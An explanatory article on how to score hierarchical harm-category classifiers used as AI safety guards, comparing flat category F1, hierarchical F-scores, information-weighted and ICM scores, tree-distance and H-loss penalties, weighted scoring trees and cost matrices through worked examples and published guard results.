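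More detailed risk types can also help a model detect risky steps. When Qwen3-32B chose among twelve types instead of five, its F1 for locating those steps, ignoring type, rose from 36.97 to 51.31. The researchers suggest that the detailed descriptions gave it clues about what to look for. A longer list of harms may therefore improve detection even for a service that doesn't use the type names.

### What category scores leave out

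Mo and colleagues left safe conversations out of their category scores to separate identifying the type of harm from the simpler task of detecting harm. The drawback is that false alarms can't lower these scores, even if a classifier labels every cooking question "weapons".

Among the guards with no training on GuardZoo, ShieldGemma-9B had the highest macro category F1, at 40.79. Qwen3Guard-8B had only 26.63, although it was better at detecting unsafe conversations, with an F1 of 80.23 against 75.61. ShieldGemma's accuracy on safe versus unsafe was 63.74%. Together with its F1 for detecting unsafe conversations, this implies that safe conversations it correctly let through made up only about 7.5% of the test set. The same arithmetic for the other guards shows that safe conversations made up between 37% and 42% of the set. ShieldGemma, the guard someone would choose by macro category F1, must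 therefore have flagged about four out of five safe conversations, which made it nearly unusable. Qwen3Guard flagged between a quarter and a third.

A similar pattern appears in a test of guards for household robots. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) showed models a scene and a planned action, such as watering a plant above a power strip. The models had to decide whether the action was risky and, if so, name one of seven types of risk. Gemma-3-27B named the right type in 63.7% of the risky scenes, but it was right about whether there was a risk only 45.3% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The first score leaves out harmless scenes, so it doesn't show how poorly the model tells them apart from risky ones.

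Publishing a safety score alongside the category score helps only if the test contains enough safe material. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing et al., 2026) describes a small, fast classifier that checks an AI agent's actions before they take effect. On content moderation, the classifier had a safety accuracy of 85.20% and a category F1 of 61.86. It let through 1.76% of the unsafe content and flagged 54.31% of the safe content. These figures imply that about a quarter of the test records were safe, so a program that flagged everything would have been about 75% accurate.

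One part of that test is VLSBench, which Wang and colleagues list as containing only unsafe requests. The classifier got the safety label right on all 1,490 VLSBench records, but its category F1 was only 52.55. A classifier that flagged everything would also get a perfect safety score there, so only the category score gives information about the classifier's judgment.

A reader would need the full confusion matrix to find out how often the classifier detected a harm but put it in the wrong category. The difference between 85.20 and 61.86 does not measure this, because one figure is an accuracy and the other an F1, and only 9,806 of the 11,909 records had category labels.

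Missing annotations create another gap. A dataset may label violence but not privacy, so nobody knows whether a prediction of "privacy" is wrong. In a smaller test with 128 cases, Hu and colleagues ignored predictions in categories that the source had not annotated. When they gave the model all the policies in one long prompt, it named categories outside the source's list in 115 cases. Because the scoring ignored those extra labels, the model's category F1 was 20.65, not far below the 24.73 it reached when it first selected a single policy. They also reported a strict score that required the exact set of labels with nothing from outside the list. The long prompt scored 2.56% on that measure and the selected policy 19.66%.

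An evaluator might also compute category accuracy only on messages that the classifier has flagged. A reviewer can use this figure to judge how far to trust the label on an item in the queue. But it excludes every harmful message the classifier missed, so a classifier that flags only the obvious cases can score highly. B would score 100% on the harmful messages it flagged, despite missing a fifth of all harmful messages.

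In HINTBench, two models swap ranks depending on whether accuracy at naming risk types is measured over the risky steps each model found or over all risky steps. With five broad types, Qwen3-14B named the correct type for about 70% of the risky steps it found, compared with about 60% for DeepSeek-V3.2. But Qwen3-14B found 21% of the risky steps, while DeepSeek-V3.2 found 45%. As a share of all risky steps, DeepSeek-V3.2 named the correct type for 27% and Qwen3-14B for 15%.

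### Part credit for severity but not for category

None of these seven evaluations gives partial credit for a wrong category that is close to the right one in the category tree. The sample is small, and other papers may give such credit. HINTBench comes closest, because its separate scores for broad and narrow types let readers estimate how many errors are near misses.

Two of the papers measure how far a predicted severity level is from the correct one. Wang and colleagues report that their largest guard chose the exact safety level in 71.50% of cases and came within one level in 96.60%. Its average error was about a third of a level. Hu and colleagues report both average error and exact accuracy for severity. When scoring categories, both papers treat all wrong answers alike. Severity levels are ordered, so level 2 is closer to level 3 than to level 5, but measuring distance between categories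 requires someone to decide first which harms are close.

A score called "hierarchical" may not give partial credit. Jev-Guard picks the policy for a case by moving down a tree with 73 leaves, and Hu and colleagues report a "hierarchical routing accuracy" of 93.10% on 1,000 cases. An answer is correct only if it reaches the exact leaf. Of the 69 errors, 61 first went wrong inside the cybersecurity branch, after the classifier had chosen the right general area. These errors lower the score as much as sending a cybersecurity case to the privacy policies would.

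## How do hierarchical precision and recall give part credit?

Hierarchical precision and recall compare sets of categories instead of single labels. Each label is replaced by its ancestor set, which contains the label and every category above it except the root. In Tree 1, the ancestor set of "threats" is threats, Violence and Harmful, and that of "weapon instructions" is weapon instructions, Violence and Harmful. A classifier that confuses the two labels gets credit for two of the three categories.

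The score comes from research on genes. In *Functional Annotation of Genes Using Hierarchical Text Categorization* (2005), Kiritchenko, Matwin and Famili sorted biomedical articles into the Gene Ontology, a standard hierarchy of gene functions. One of their datasets had 1,025 categories on 12 levels, so a classifier could easily be nearly right. They wanted a score that would give credit for partly correct answers and penalize distant errors more than near ones, and errors at the top of the hierarchy more than errors lower down. Kiritchenko, Matwin and colleagues returned to the subject in *Learning and Evaluation in the Presence of Class Hierarchies* (2006). The score is still in use. *UkrMeme* (Andrushko, Schmitt and Solopova, 2026), for example, uses it to measure how well AI models recognize persuasion techniques in Ukrainian war memes.

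### The formulas

For each message, let T be the ancestor set of the true label and P the ancestor set of the predicted label. Vertical bars give the number of categories in a set, T ∩ P is what the two sets share, and Σ adds up over all messages:

- Hierarchical precision (hP) = Σ|T ∩ P| / Σ|P|
- Hierarchical recall (hR) = Σ|T ∩ P| / Σ|T|
- Hierarchical F-score (hF) = 2 × hP × hR / (hP + hR)

In the 2005 paper's worked example, the true set has four categories, the predicted set has two, and they share one, so precision is 1/2 and recall is 1/4. The *Metrics* documentation for HiClass, a software library for hierarchical classification, gives the same formulas.

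In Tree 1, every harmful leaf has an ancestor set of three categories, while the ancestor set of "Safe" contains only "Safe" itself.

| Outcome | True set | Predicted set | Shared | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful message, exact label | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Harmful message, sibling confusion | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Harmful message, wrong-branch confusion | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
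| Harmful message, miss | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0/1 | 0/3 |
| Safe message, labelled safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Safe message, false alarm | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0/3 | 0/1 |

The formulas also give part credit when a label is too broad or too specific. If the classifier answers "Violence" when the true label is "threats", everything it predicted is right, so precision is 1, but it left out one of the three true categories, so recall is 2/3. If it answers "threats" when the true label is only "Violence", precision is 2/3 and recall is 1.

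Errors near the top of the tree lower the score more because the two labels share a smaller fraction of their categories. Two sibling leaves share two of their three categories, but if the true label is "Violence" and the classifier predicts "Sexual", the labels share only "Harmful", which is one of two. Counting steps through the tree gives two in both cases, which is why Kiritchenko and colleagues rejected the distance measure then in common use.

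The 2005 paper showed by argument that its score has the intended properties. In *An Analysis of Hierarchical Text Classification Using Word Embeddings*, Stein, Jaques and Valiati (2018) complain that no experiment backed the claim that the score was better than flat scores. The 2005 experiments compared ways of training a classifier. On articles about biological processes, a classifier trained on labels with all their ancestors added had an hF of 59.3, against 15.1 for one trained on the original labels alone. Adding ancestors trains a classifier to predict the same ancestor labels that hF gives credit for, so the higher hF is little evidence that the score gives credit for the right things.

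### Why B overtakes A

On the 200 harmful messages, A's 120 exact labels each share three categories with the true label, its 60 sibling confusions share two, its 10 wrong-branch confusions share one, and its 10 misses share none. A therefore recovers 490 of the 600 true categories, a hierarchical recall of 81.7%. B has 160 exact labels and 40 misses, so it recovers 480 of 600, or 80.0%, slightly less than A.

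On all 1,000 messages, the hierarchical F-score puts B ahead.

| All 1,000 messages | A | B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shared categories | 1,250 | 1,240 |
| True categories | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Predicted categories | 1,460 | 1,400 |
| Hierarchical recall | 89.3% | 88.6% |
| Hierarchical precision | 85.6% | 88.6% |
| Hierarchical F-score | 87.4% | 88.6% |

The order of A and B reverses because precision penalizes misses lightly. A classifier that misses a threat predicts only one category, "Safe", so it makes one wrong prediction. If it labels the threat "encouragement" of self-harm, it predicts three categories, and two of them are wrong. The 800 safe messages don't cause the reversal, since A and B label them equally well and B already has the higher F-score on the harmful messages alone (85.7% against 83.1%).

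The F-score counts both kinds of mistake, wrong categories in the prediction and true categories left out of it:

| Error | Wrong categories predicted | True categories left out | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sibling confusion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong-branch confusion | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Miss | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| False alarm | 3 | 1 | 4 |

In Tree 1, a sibling confusion counts about half as much as a miss, and a wrong-branch confusion counts about the same as a miss. A's 60 sibling confusions are therefore equivalent to roughly 30 misses. With its 10 wrong-branch confusions and 10 real misses, A has the equivalent of about 50 misses and B has 40.

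Nobody chose that price of one half. It follows from the number of levels in the tree and from the decision to give precision and recall equal weight. Kiritchenko and colleagues did allow for unequal weights, through a setting called β:

hF(β) = (β² + 1) × hP × hR / (β² × hP + hR)

They set β to 1. A larger β gives more weight to recall, and a β of 2 is a common choice when missing something is worse than a false alarm. At β = 2, B still leads by 88.57% to 88.53%, and A overtakes it only when β passes about 2.08. An evaluator who thinks misses are the main danger could therefore choose a β of 2 and still rank B first, even though B has four times as many misses as A.

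### Adding up or averaging

Like micro category F1, the formulas above sum counts over all messages before dividing, so a message with a large ancestor set counts for more. In the running example, harmful messages are 20% of the test but account for 600 of the 1,400 true categories, or 43%.

The alternative is to compute an F-score for each message and average the scores with equal weight. An exact label or a correct "Safe" scores 1, a sibling confusion 2/3, a wrong-branch confusion 1/3, and a miss or false alarm 0. A averages 92.3% and B averages 92.0%, so A again scores higher.

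The two methods disagree mainly about misses. In a wrong-branch confusion, four of the six entries in the true and predicted sets combined are mistaken, while in a miss all four entries are. When each example is scored on its own, the miss therefore gets no credit and the wrong-branch confusion gets some. Most of that difference disappears when the categories are summed across all examples before scoring.

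Choosing between the summed score and the average per meme changes rankings in practice too. Andrushko and colleagues tested four models on 200 memes, each labelled with one or more of 22 persuasion techniques or with "No Propaganda". Given both the image and its text, GPT-4.1-mini scored higher than Qwen3-VL-8B on the sum (0.384 to 0.342) but slightly lower on the average (0.270 to 0.276). Given only the text, it again scored higher on the sum (0.343 to 0.326) but lower on the average (0.235 to 0.388). A likely reason is that a large share of the memes use no persuasion technique. Such a meme has a small true set, so it adds little to the sum but counts as much as any other meme in the average, and Qwen3-VL-8B may have recognized more of them.

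The same researchers report a third version, which computes an F-score for every node of the taxonomy and averages the scores. Like macro category F1, it gives rare and common categories equal weight. No model reached 0.20 on the Ukrainian memes by this measure, because all of them did badly on the less common techniques. A paper that reports a "hierarchical F1" without naming the kind of average omits a choice that can change which model scores highest.

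Baselines also matter because part credit raises the score of a guess. On a second set of 158 translated memes, the researchers assigned techniques at random according to how common each one was. These guesses had a summed hF of 0.376, compared with 0.613 for the best model. Some of the credit for guessing comes from broad categories that many techniques share.

### Several labels on one message

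If a message has several labels, the evaluator merges their ancestor sets and counts each category once. Suppose a message contains a threat and encouragement of self-harm, and the classifier returns "weapon instructions" and "method information". The true set is threats, encouragement, Violence, Self-harm and Harmful. The predicted set is weapon instructions, method information, Violence, Self-harm and Harmful. The two sets have five categories each and share three, so precision and recall are both 3/5.

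When a message has several labels, the evaluator doesn't have to decide which predicted label belongs with which true label, an awkward choice that scores based on pairs require. But two sibling confusions in one message score 3/5, while one sibling confusion in a message with a single label scores 2/3, even though the classifier made the same kind of mistake each time. It scores lower on the message with two harms because it gets credit for "Harmful" only once.

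An extra label lowers precision relatively little if it is close to a correct one. Suppose a message is only a threat, but a classifier labels it both "threats" and "weapon instructions". Counting their ancestors, these labels make four predicted categories. Three are correct, so precision is 3/4, and recall is 1.

### Counting only up to the lowest common ancestor

Kosmopoulos and colleagues object that counting every ancestor distorts the score, because categories far above an error affect how bad it looks. In one of the small cases they constructed, a text has a single true category and the classifier returns two of its siblings instead. All three categories sit under node B, which sits under node A. The hierarchical F-score is 0.57, and part of it is credit for A, which has no bearing on the mistake. If the taxonomy had one more node above A, the score would rise to 0.67 for the same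 output.

A category with two parents can distort the score in the opposite direction. For example, a taxonomy might put publishing someone's home address under both privacy and harassment. Both parents then enter the ancestor set, so a classifier that wrongly predicts this category gets an extra wrong ancestor. In a constructed example, the second parent lowers the score from 0.66 to 0.57.

Their remedy is to stop counting at the lowest common ancestor, the most specific category that contains both the true and the predicted label. The evaluator computes precision, recall and F-score using only the two labels, their lowest common ancestor and any categories in between. In the case with nodes A and B, the score becomes 0.40 however many nodes are above B. In the case with two parents, it is 0.50 with or without the second parent.

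In another of their cases, a classifier finds the right category but adds a wrong one. In one version, the wrong category is a sibling of the right one. In the other, it branches off one level higher, so it is further from the right one. The ordinary hierarchical F-score is 0.89 in both versions because the extra label adds exactly one wrong category to the set. The F-score based on the lowest common ancestor is 0.80 for the sibling and 0.66 for the more distant category.

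That seems the better behaviour, but in the second version recall also falls to 0.66, even though the classifier found the only true label. The evaluator connects the wrong label to the true one through their common ancestor, then counts the node between that ancestor and the true label as missed. So this kind of recall doesn't measure the share of true labels that a classifier found.

For a safety classifier, the remedy has a more serious drawback. In Tree 1, the results for a harmful message are:

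| Error | Lowest common ancestor | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sibling confusion | the branch, e.g. Violence | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Wrong-branch confusion | Harmful | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Miss | root | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.33 |

A threat and a safe message share only the root, so the root has to count, and a threat labelled safe gets credit for it. The F-score is then the same whether the classifier labels a threat as encouragement of self-harm or as safe, and precision alone is higher when it labels the threat as safe. Averaged over all 1,000 messages, B scores 94.7% and A 93.0%, a wider gap in B's favour than the ordinary hierarchical F-score gives.

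On Tree 1, an older set-based score behaves better than those proposed by Kosmopoulos and colleagues, who wrote that they had found no such case. Ordinary hierarchical recall gives a wrong-branch confusion 1/3 and a miss zero. This advantage disappears on Tree 2, which has no "Harmful" node. Kosmopoulos and colleagues had web directories and encyclopedias in mind, where filing an article about music under food is about the worst error possible. Those hierarchies have no "harmless" category, and a safety classifier's most dangerous error is to put harmful content there.

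Later work often reports both versions. Stein and colleagues compared text classifiers on news articles, and their best result was an F-score of 0.893 by the lowest-common-ancestor method. Because every wrong answer also earns some credit, this score doesn't mean that 89.3% of articles were classified correctly. Researchers also haven't settled which score to use, and *Revisiting Hierarchical Text Classification* (2024) calls the evaluation of such classifiers an ongoing area of research.

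### Giving rare categories more weight

All the scores so far give every category the same weight, whether it contains half the messages or one in a million. Biologists who predict protein functions found that this lets a crude method score well. Clark and Radivojac (2013), in *Information-theoretic evaluation of predicted ontological annotations*, point out that 72% of the proteins in their molecular-function data carried the label "binding". They tested a method that gives every protein the same predictions, based only on how common each label is. For predicting where in a cell proteins act, its best F-score was 0.64, compared with 0.63 for a standard method that looks for proteins with similar sequences.

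Their answer is to weight each category by how much information it adds to its parent:

weight = −log₂(share of the parent's items that belong to the category)

A category that contains half of its parent's items has a weight of 1 bit, and one that contains a thirty-second has a weight of 5 bits. Weighted precision and recall use the same formulas as before, but add up the categories' weights instead of counting the categories.

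To see how this affects rare harms, suppose half the harmful messages in Tree 1 are sexual and one in 32 of those is child exploitation.

| Category | Share of parent | Weight in bits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safe | 80% | 0.32 |
| Harmful | 20% | 2.32 |
| Sexual | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| adult content | 31/32 | 0.05 |
| child exploitation | 1/32 | 5.00 |

If the classifier labels a child exploitation message "adult content", it gets credit for Harmful and Sexual, which account for 3.32 of the 8.32 bits. Recall for that message is therefore 40%, compared with 67% without weights. Missing a case of child exploitation loses 8.32 bits, while missing a case of adult content loses 3.37, so the child exploitation case counts about two and a half times as much in the total. Most people would want both changes in a safety score.

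The reverse error, adult content labelled "child exploitation", gives a recall of 99% and a precision of 40%. The weights therefore distinguish the two errors if the evaluator looks at precision and recall separately, but the F-score is 57% for both.

Clark and Radivojac also suggest reporting the bits themselves. "Remaining uncertainty" is the weight of the true categories that the prediction left out, and "misinformation" is the weight of the wrong categories that it included. For a missed case of child exploitation, these are 8.32 and 0.32 bits. These values fit a miss well, because the classifier left out everything important and added almost no false detail.

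The weights can also change whether A or B scores higher. If the six harms are equally common, "Harmful" is worth 2.32 bits, a branch 1.58 bits and a leaf 1 bit, so confusing two sibling harms loses only the 1 bit for the leaf. On all 1,000 messages, A's weighted F-score is 83.4% and B's is 83.1%. A program that labels everything "Safe" scores 66.7% without weights but 33.0% with them, because "Safe" is so easy to guess that a correct "Safe" label is worth only a third of a bit.

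If some leaves are very rare, the result could easily reverse. If A's sibling confusions mostly involved child exploitation, the penalty for each would be 5 bits instead of 1, and the evaluator would have to know which harms A confused before deciding which classifier did better.

Amigó and Delgado (2022), in *Evaluating Extreme Hierarchical Multi-label Classification*, tested whether scores account for how rare a category is. They generated artificial data with 700 categories and made pairs of copies with errors added, one with clearly worse errors than the other. A score passed if it was higher for the better copy, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. When one copy had lost labels from common categories and the other from rare ones, the hierarchical F-score passed in 46.6% of cases, no better than chance. When the copies differed in how close the wrong label was to the true one,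 it passed every time.

Their own score, the Information Contrast Model (ICM), passed both tests every time. For a message with one true and one predicted label, it is:

ICM = 3 × IC(lowest common ancestor) − IC(true label) − IC(predicted label)

IC, the information content of a category, is −log₂ of the share of all messages that belong to it. With six equally common harms in Tree 1, an exact label scores 4.9, a sibling confusion 1.9, a wrong-branch confusion −2.8 and a miss −5.2. In the example where child exploitation is rare, labelling it "adult content" scores −1.7 and missing it scores −8.6. A safety team might rank these outcomes in much the same way, but a miss doesn't always score lowest. In the same example, labelling a threat "child exploitation" scores about one point lower than labelling it safe, because a wrong label lowers the score more when its category is rarer.

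ICM is the official score in EXIST, a yearly competition to detect sexist posts and memes. The competition's labels are nested, because a meme is either not sexist or belongs to one or more of five kinds of sexism. A winning score can be negative. The system described in *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026* (Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues, 2026) came first at predicting how annotators had divided their votes among the five kinds, with a score of −2.89. The organizers rescaled that to 0.35, on a scale where 0.5 corresponds to a raw score of zero.

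ICM can also rank systems differently from F1 when there is no hierarchy. *SafeSpeech* (2025) lists results from an earlier EXIST task that asked only whether a post was sexist. One system had a higher F1 than another (0.76 against 0.75) but a lower ICM (0.58 against 0.60). Although the gaps are small, the reversal must come from how each score weights the two possible answers, since the task has no related categories that could earn part credit.

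Weighting by information gives rarer categories more weight, but rarer harms aren't necessarily more serious. Traffic offences may be rarer than threats of violence in a chatbot's logs, and confusions about traffic law would then be penalized more. The weights also change with the data. Clark and Radivojac calculate theirs from the frequencies in a protein database. If a safety team calculated its weights from a test set, they would depend on the mix of examples its builders chose. Builders often add extra examples of rare harms so that there are enough to measure. If they added examples of child exploitation until it made up half of the sexual messages, its weight would fall from 5 bits to 1, and confusing it with adult content would be penalized no more than any other sibling confusion.

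## How do distance losses and cost matrices price each error?

A loss is a score that goes up as a classifier gets worse. Many losses assign a fixed penalty to each pair of true and predicted labels, then add up the penalties for all the classifier's errors. Anyone can then look up the penalty for a sibling confusion and compare it with the penalty for a miss. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2025) describes evaluation metrics in general as functions that assign a penalty to every such pair. The summed hierarchical F-score doesn't quite fit this description, because the effect of one error on it depends on the rest of the test.

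### Four losses that use the tree

The simplest distance loss is tree distance, which Dekel, Keshet and Singer (2004) define in *Large Margin Hierarchical Classification* as the number of edges on the path between the true and predicted labels. In Tree 1, confusing "threats" with its sibling "weapon instructions" has a loss of 2, because the path goes up one edge to Violence and down one. The path from "threats" to "encouragement" has four edges and passes through Harmful. The path from "threats" to "Safe" also has four, three up to the root and one down. Labeling a threat as safe therefore has the same loss as placing it in the wrong branch of Harmful.

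Dekel and colleagues wanted a classifier that might pick a sibling of the right label but would avoid labels in a different part of the tree. They tested their method on web pages and speech sounds. Neither set of labels has a category like "Safe", which sits near the top of the tree and so is only a few edges from every harm.

Another loss, the symmetric difference, counts the categories that appear in either the true or the predicted ancestor set, but not both. Dekel and colleagues point out that it equals the tree distance when there is one true and one predicted label. The hierarchical F-score counts the same mistakes, so that score and tree distance both penalize a sibling confusion about half as much as a miss.

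Like the hierarchical F-score, the symmetric difference also works when a message has several labels. But Kosmopoulos and colleagues object that it gives no credit for correct categories. A message with nine categories right and one wrong gets an error of 1, the same as a message with one right and one wrong. They found that this leads systems to predict fewer categories, since a wrong guess usually adds more to the error than a right one removes.

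The third loss is height. *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?* (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2010) defines it as the number of edges on the longest path from the lowest common ancestor of the true and predicted labels down to a leaf. In Tree 1, height is 1 for a sibling confusion, 2 for a wrong-branch confusion and 3 for a miss. Unlike tree distance, height gives a miss the largest loss of the three.

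Deng and colleagues sorted images into 10,184 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They note that heights work like a logarithmic scale, because going up one level can more than double the number of categories under a node. This reasoning doesn't carry over well to safety. In Tree 1, Violence has two leaves below it, Harmful has six and the root has seven. The step from Harmful to the root adds only one leaf, but it separates naming the wrong harm from missing the harm entirely.

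Their cost also depends partly on the direction of the error. A prediction below the true label costs 0, so if a message describes a beating and its true label is only "Violence", the classifier can answer "threats" without penalty. The opposite error, answering "Violence" for a threat, costs 1. Answering "weapon instructions" for a threat also costs 1, although "Violence" is correct and "weapon instructions" is wrong. Plaud and colleagues call a metric "hierarchically reasonable" only if it avoids such ties. For example, when the true label is "guitar", answering "musical instrument" should cost less than answering "piano". Tree distance meets this condition, with a cost of 1 for the broad label and 2 for the wrong one.

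The last of the four is the H-loss, introduced in *Incremental Algorithms for Hierarchical Classification* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni, 2006). It follows each path down from the top, counts the first category where the prediction and the truth differ, and ignores everything below it. If a classifier fails to label an article as sports, also failing to label it as soccer adds nothing to the loss.

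In Tree 1, every error then has a loss of 2. Suppose the true label is "threats". Predicting "weapon instructions" omits one leaf and adds another. If the classifier predicts "encouragement", the first mistakes are omitting Violence and adding Self-harm, and the wrong leaves below them add nothing to the loss. Predicting "Safe" omits Harmful and adds Safe. When every message has one leaf as its label, this hierarchical loss is twice the flat score.

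The H-loss becomes more useful when categories have different weights. An earlier paper with the same title, *Incremental Algorithms for Hierarchical Classification* by Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues, divides a total weight of 1 equally among the top-level categories, then divides each category's share equally among its children. In Tree 1, Safe and Harmful get 1/2 each, each branch gets 1/6 and each leaf under a branch gets 1/12. The loss is now 1 for a miss, 1/3 for a wrong-branch confusion and 1/6 for a sibling confusion.

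| | Tree distance | Height | H-loss, equal costs | H-loss, divided costs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sibling confusion | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1/6 |
| Wrong-branch confusion | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Miss | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| False alarm | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total for A | 360 | 230 | 240 | 63 |
| Total for B | 320 | 240 | 160 | 80 |

A has the lower loss by height and by the H-loss with divided costs, and B has the lower loss by the other two. (All these prices depend on the tree, and Tree 2 changes some of them.)

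All four columns give a false alarm the same penalty as a miss. Tree distance always does this because the path from "threats" to "Safe" is as long as the path back. A service's operators might consider delivering a real threat far worse than blocking a harmless recipe, or the opposite if they are overwhelmed by false alarms, but none of these losses can represent either view.

Kosmopoulos and colleagues add that the H-loss favours classifiers that stop high up in the tree. If a classifier labels a threat only "Harmful", the H-loss counts just its first mistake, the missing Violence label, so the loss is 1 when all categories have equal weight. Confusing two sibling categories gives a loss of 2, so when the type of violence is uncertain, a guard can reduce its loss by answering only "Harmful". Tree distance gives both errors the same loss.

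The choice of loss can also change which real classifier scores better. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with a hierarchical version of it on medical abstracts with 94 possible categories. The hierarchical version scored better on the H-loss with equal costs (1.170 against 1.206), but the ordinary one scored better on the symmetric difference (1.872 against 1.910). With divided costs, both scored 0.044. About a quarter of the categories were at the top of this hierarchy, so even the worst mistakes added little to the loss, and it could hardly separate good systems.

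### Averaging over mistakes or over all messages

Once each error has a penalty, evaluators still have to decide what to divide the total by. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) reports the average height over mistakes alone, which measures how bad a typical mistake is, and the average over all test images, with correct answers counted as zero.

The average height per mistake and the average height per image can rank classifiers differently. On one set of images, a standard classifier got 31.6% wrong, with an average height of 6.97 per mistake and 2.20 per image. A classifier trained to place related categories close together got 41.5% wrong, with averages of 6.69 and 2.78. Its mistakes were slightly milder on average, but it made so many more that it did worse overall.

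*No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) points out that a classifier can improve its average per mistake by making extra mild mistakes. In the running example, B makes 40 misses and 40 false alarms, each with a height of 3, so its average is 3.0. If B also gave sibling labels to 40 of the harmful messages that it now labels correctly, it would make 120 mistakes instead of 80, but its average would fall to 2.3. A guard developer who published only that average could therefore report the worse classifier as an improvement.

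The average over all messages doesn't reward extra mistakes, but it may add little to plain accuracy. Bertinetto and colleagues found that it rose almost linearly with the error rate. The organizers of the ImageNet competition had dropped a hierarchical measure years earlier because it ranked the entries in the same order as the flat scores. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) similarly argues that this average favours models with fewer mistakes and doesn't really capture how severe the mistakes are. It suggests looking for methods that lower the total height of the mistakes without increasing their number.

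One safety classifier can easily make fewer errors than another but more severe ones. Classifier A makes 120 errors and classifier B makes 80, but A's total height is lower because B's errors are all misses and false alarms.

### Scoring trees with weights

In the losses so far, the shape of the tree determines the penalty for each error. *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* (Lanus, Wolodkin and Freeman, 2025) lets the evaluator adjust these penalties by putting a weight on each edge. The only rule is that the weights on every path from the root to a leaf must add up to 1. In Tree 1, the three edges on the path to "threats" share this total, while the single edge to "Safe" has a weight of 1.

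One of their scores combines a reward with a penalty. The reward is the total weight of the edges that the paths from the root to the true label and to the predicted label have in common. The penalty is the total weight of the edges that are on only one of the two paths. A last step puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (reward − penalty + 2) / 3

If the three edges on the way to a harm each have a weight of 1/3, the scores in Tree 1 are:

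| Outcome | Reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exact leaf | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Sibling confusion | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Wrong-branch confusion | 1/3 | 4/3 | 0.33 |
| Miss or false alarm | 0 | 2 | 0.00 |

A averages 0.923 on the 1,000 messages and B averages 0.920, the same as their average hierarchical F-scores computed message by message. The points lost are exactly one third of the heights, so three quite different methods assign the same relative penalties to errors on this tree.

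When both labels are leaves, the penalty makes no difference because the score always equals the reward. The penalty matters when a label is too broad. For example, if a classifier labels a threat "Violence", the reward is 2/3, the same as for a sibling confusion, but the penalty is only 1/3 and the score is 0.78. The vague answer therefore scores higher than the wrong one instead of tying with it.

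A sibling confusion loses points equal to the weight of the edge above the leaf, so an evaluator can choose the winner by moving weight up or down the tree. With weights of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 from top to bottom, a sibling confusion loses 0.03 points and A wins easily. With weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, it loses 0.6 points and B wins.

Lanus and colleagues tested this kind of choice on a tree with 11 labels and 100 imaginary samples of each. Their four "models" are fixed patterns of answers. One is always correct, and one always picks a label as far from the true one as possible. The cautious model tends to pick a category above the true one, such as its parent. The aggressive model tends to pick a more specific category, and if the true label is a leaf, it often picks a sibling. The cautious and aggressive models are each exactly right 18% of the time.

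They used three sets of weights. "Decreasing" weights put 90% of the total on the edges next to the root, and "increasing" weights put 10% there. The third set is a compromise that keeps the weights as even as possible.

| Score | Always correct | Very wrong | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flat F1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Tree distance, rescaled | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
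| Decreasing weights | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Nearly even weights | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Increasing weights | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

All four hierarchical scores show that the cautious and aggressive models are much better than the very wrong one, which the flat score hardly shows. Decreasing weights slightly favour the aggressive model, while increasing weights favour the cautious one. Increasing weights put most of the total on the lower edges, so picking the wrong leaf brings a large penalty, and stopping at its parent is penalised only two thirds as much.

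Even the model that is always correct loses points, because a correct but broad label earns less than the full reward. Lanus and colleagues therefore also divide each score by the best possible score for either the true label or the predicted label. When they used the predicted label and increasing weights, the very wrong model scored 0.77 and the cautious one only 0.62. Lanus and colleagues conclude that evaluators must design scoring trees carefully.

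That warning is sensible, but the paper's formula doesn't produce this result. Every answer from the very wrong model is a leaf, and the best possible score for a leaf is 1, so dividing by that maximum should leave the model's score at 0.10. The cautious model's score could only rise from 0.53. The reversal may come from a calculation error, in which case it isn't evidence against the weights.

Lanus and colleagues' treatment of missed objects is more useful for safety. An object detector can overlook an object, much as a guard can miss a harm. They considered adding a "nothing there" node to the tree, but then the penalty for overlooking an object would depend on how deep its label was. Instead, they gave such errors a fixed score and raised the scores of all wrong labels so that a miss could score lower. If we treat misses in Tree 1 the same way, with the offset they tested, a sibling confusion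 scores 0.75, a wrong-branch confusion 0.50 and a miss 0. With this method, a miss also no longer has to score the same as a false alarm.

### Cost matrices

A cost matrix sets the penalty for each error directly instead of deriving it from the tree. Elkan (2001) defines it in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* as a table with one entry for each combination of predicted and true class. The table below covers three of the labels in the running example. Its numbers are invented, and a missed case of child exploitation has a penalty of 100.

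| True label | Predicted: Safe | Predicted: adult content | Predicted: child exploitation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| adult content | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| child exploitation | 100 | 90 | 0 |

Labelling child exploitation "adult content" carries nine times the penalty of the reverse error, because the service would deliver the material and no reviewer would see it. A distance loss can't represent this difference, because the distance between two categories is the same in both directions.

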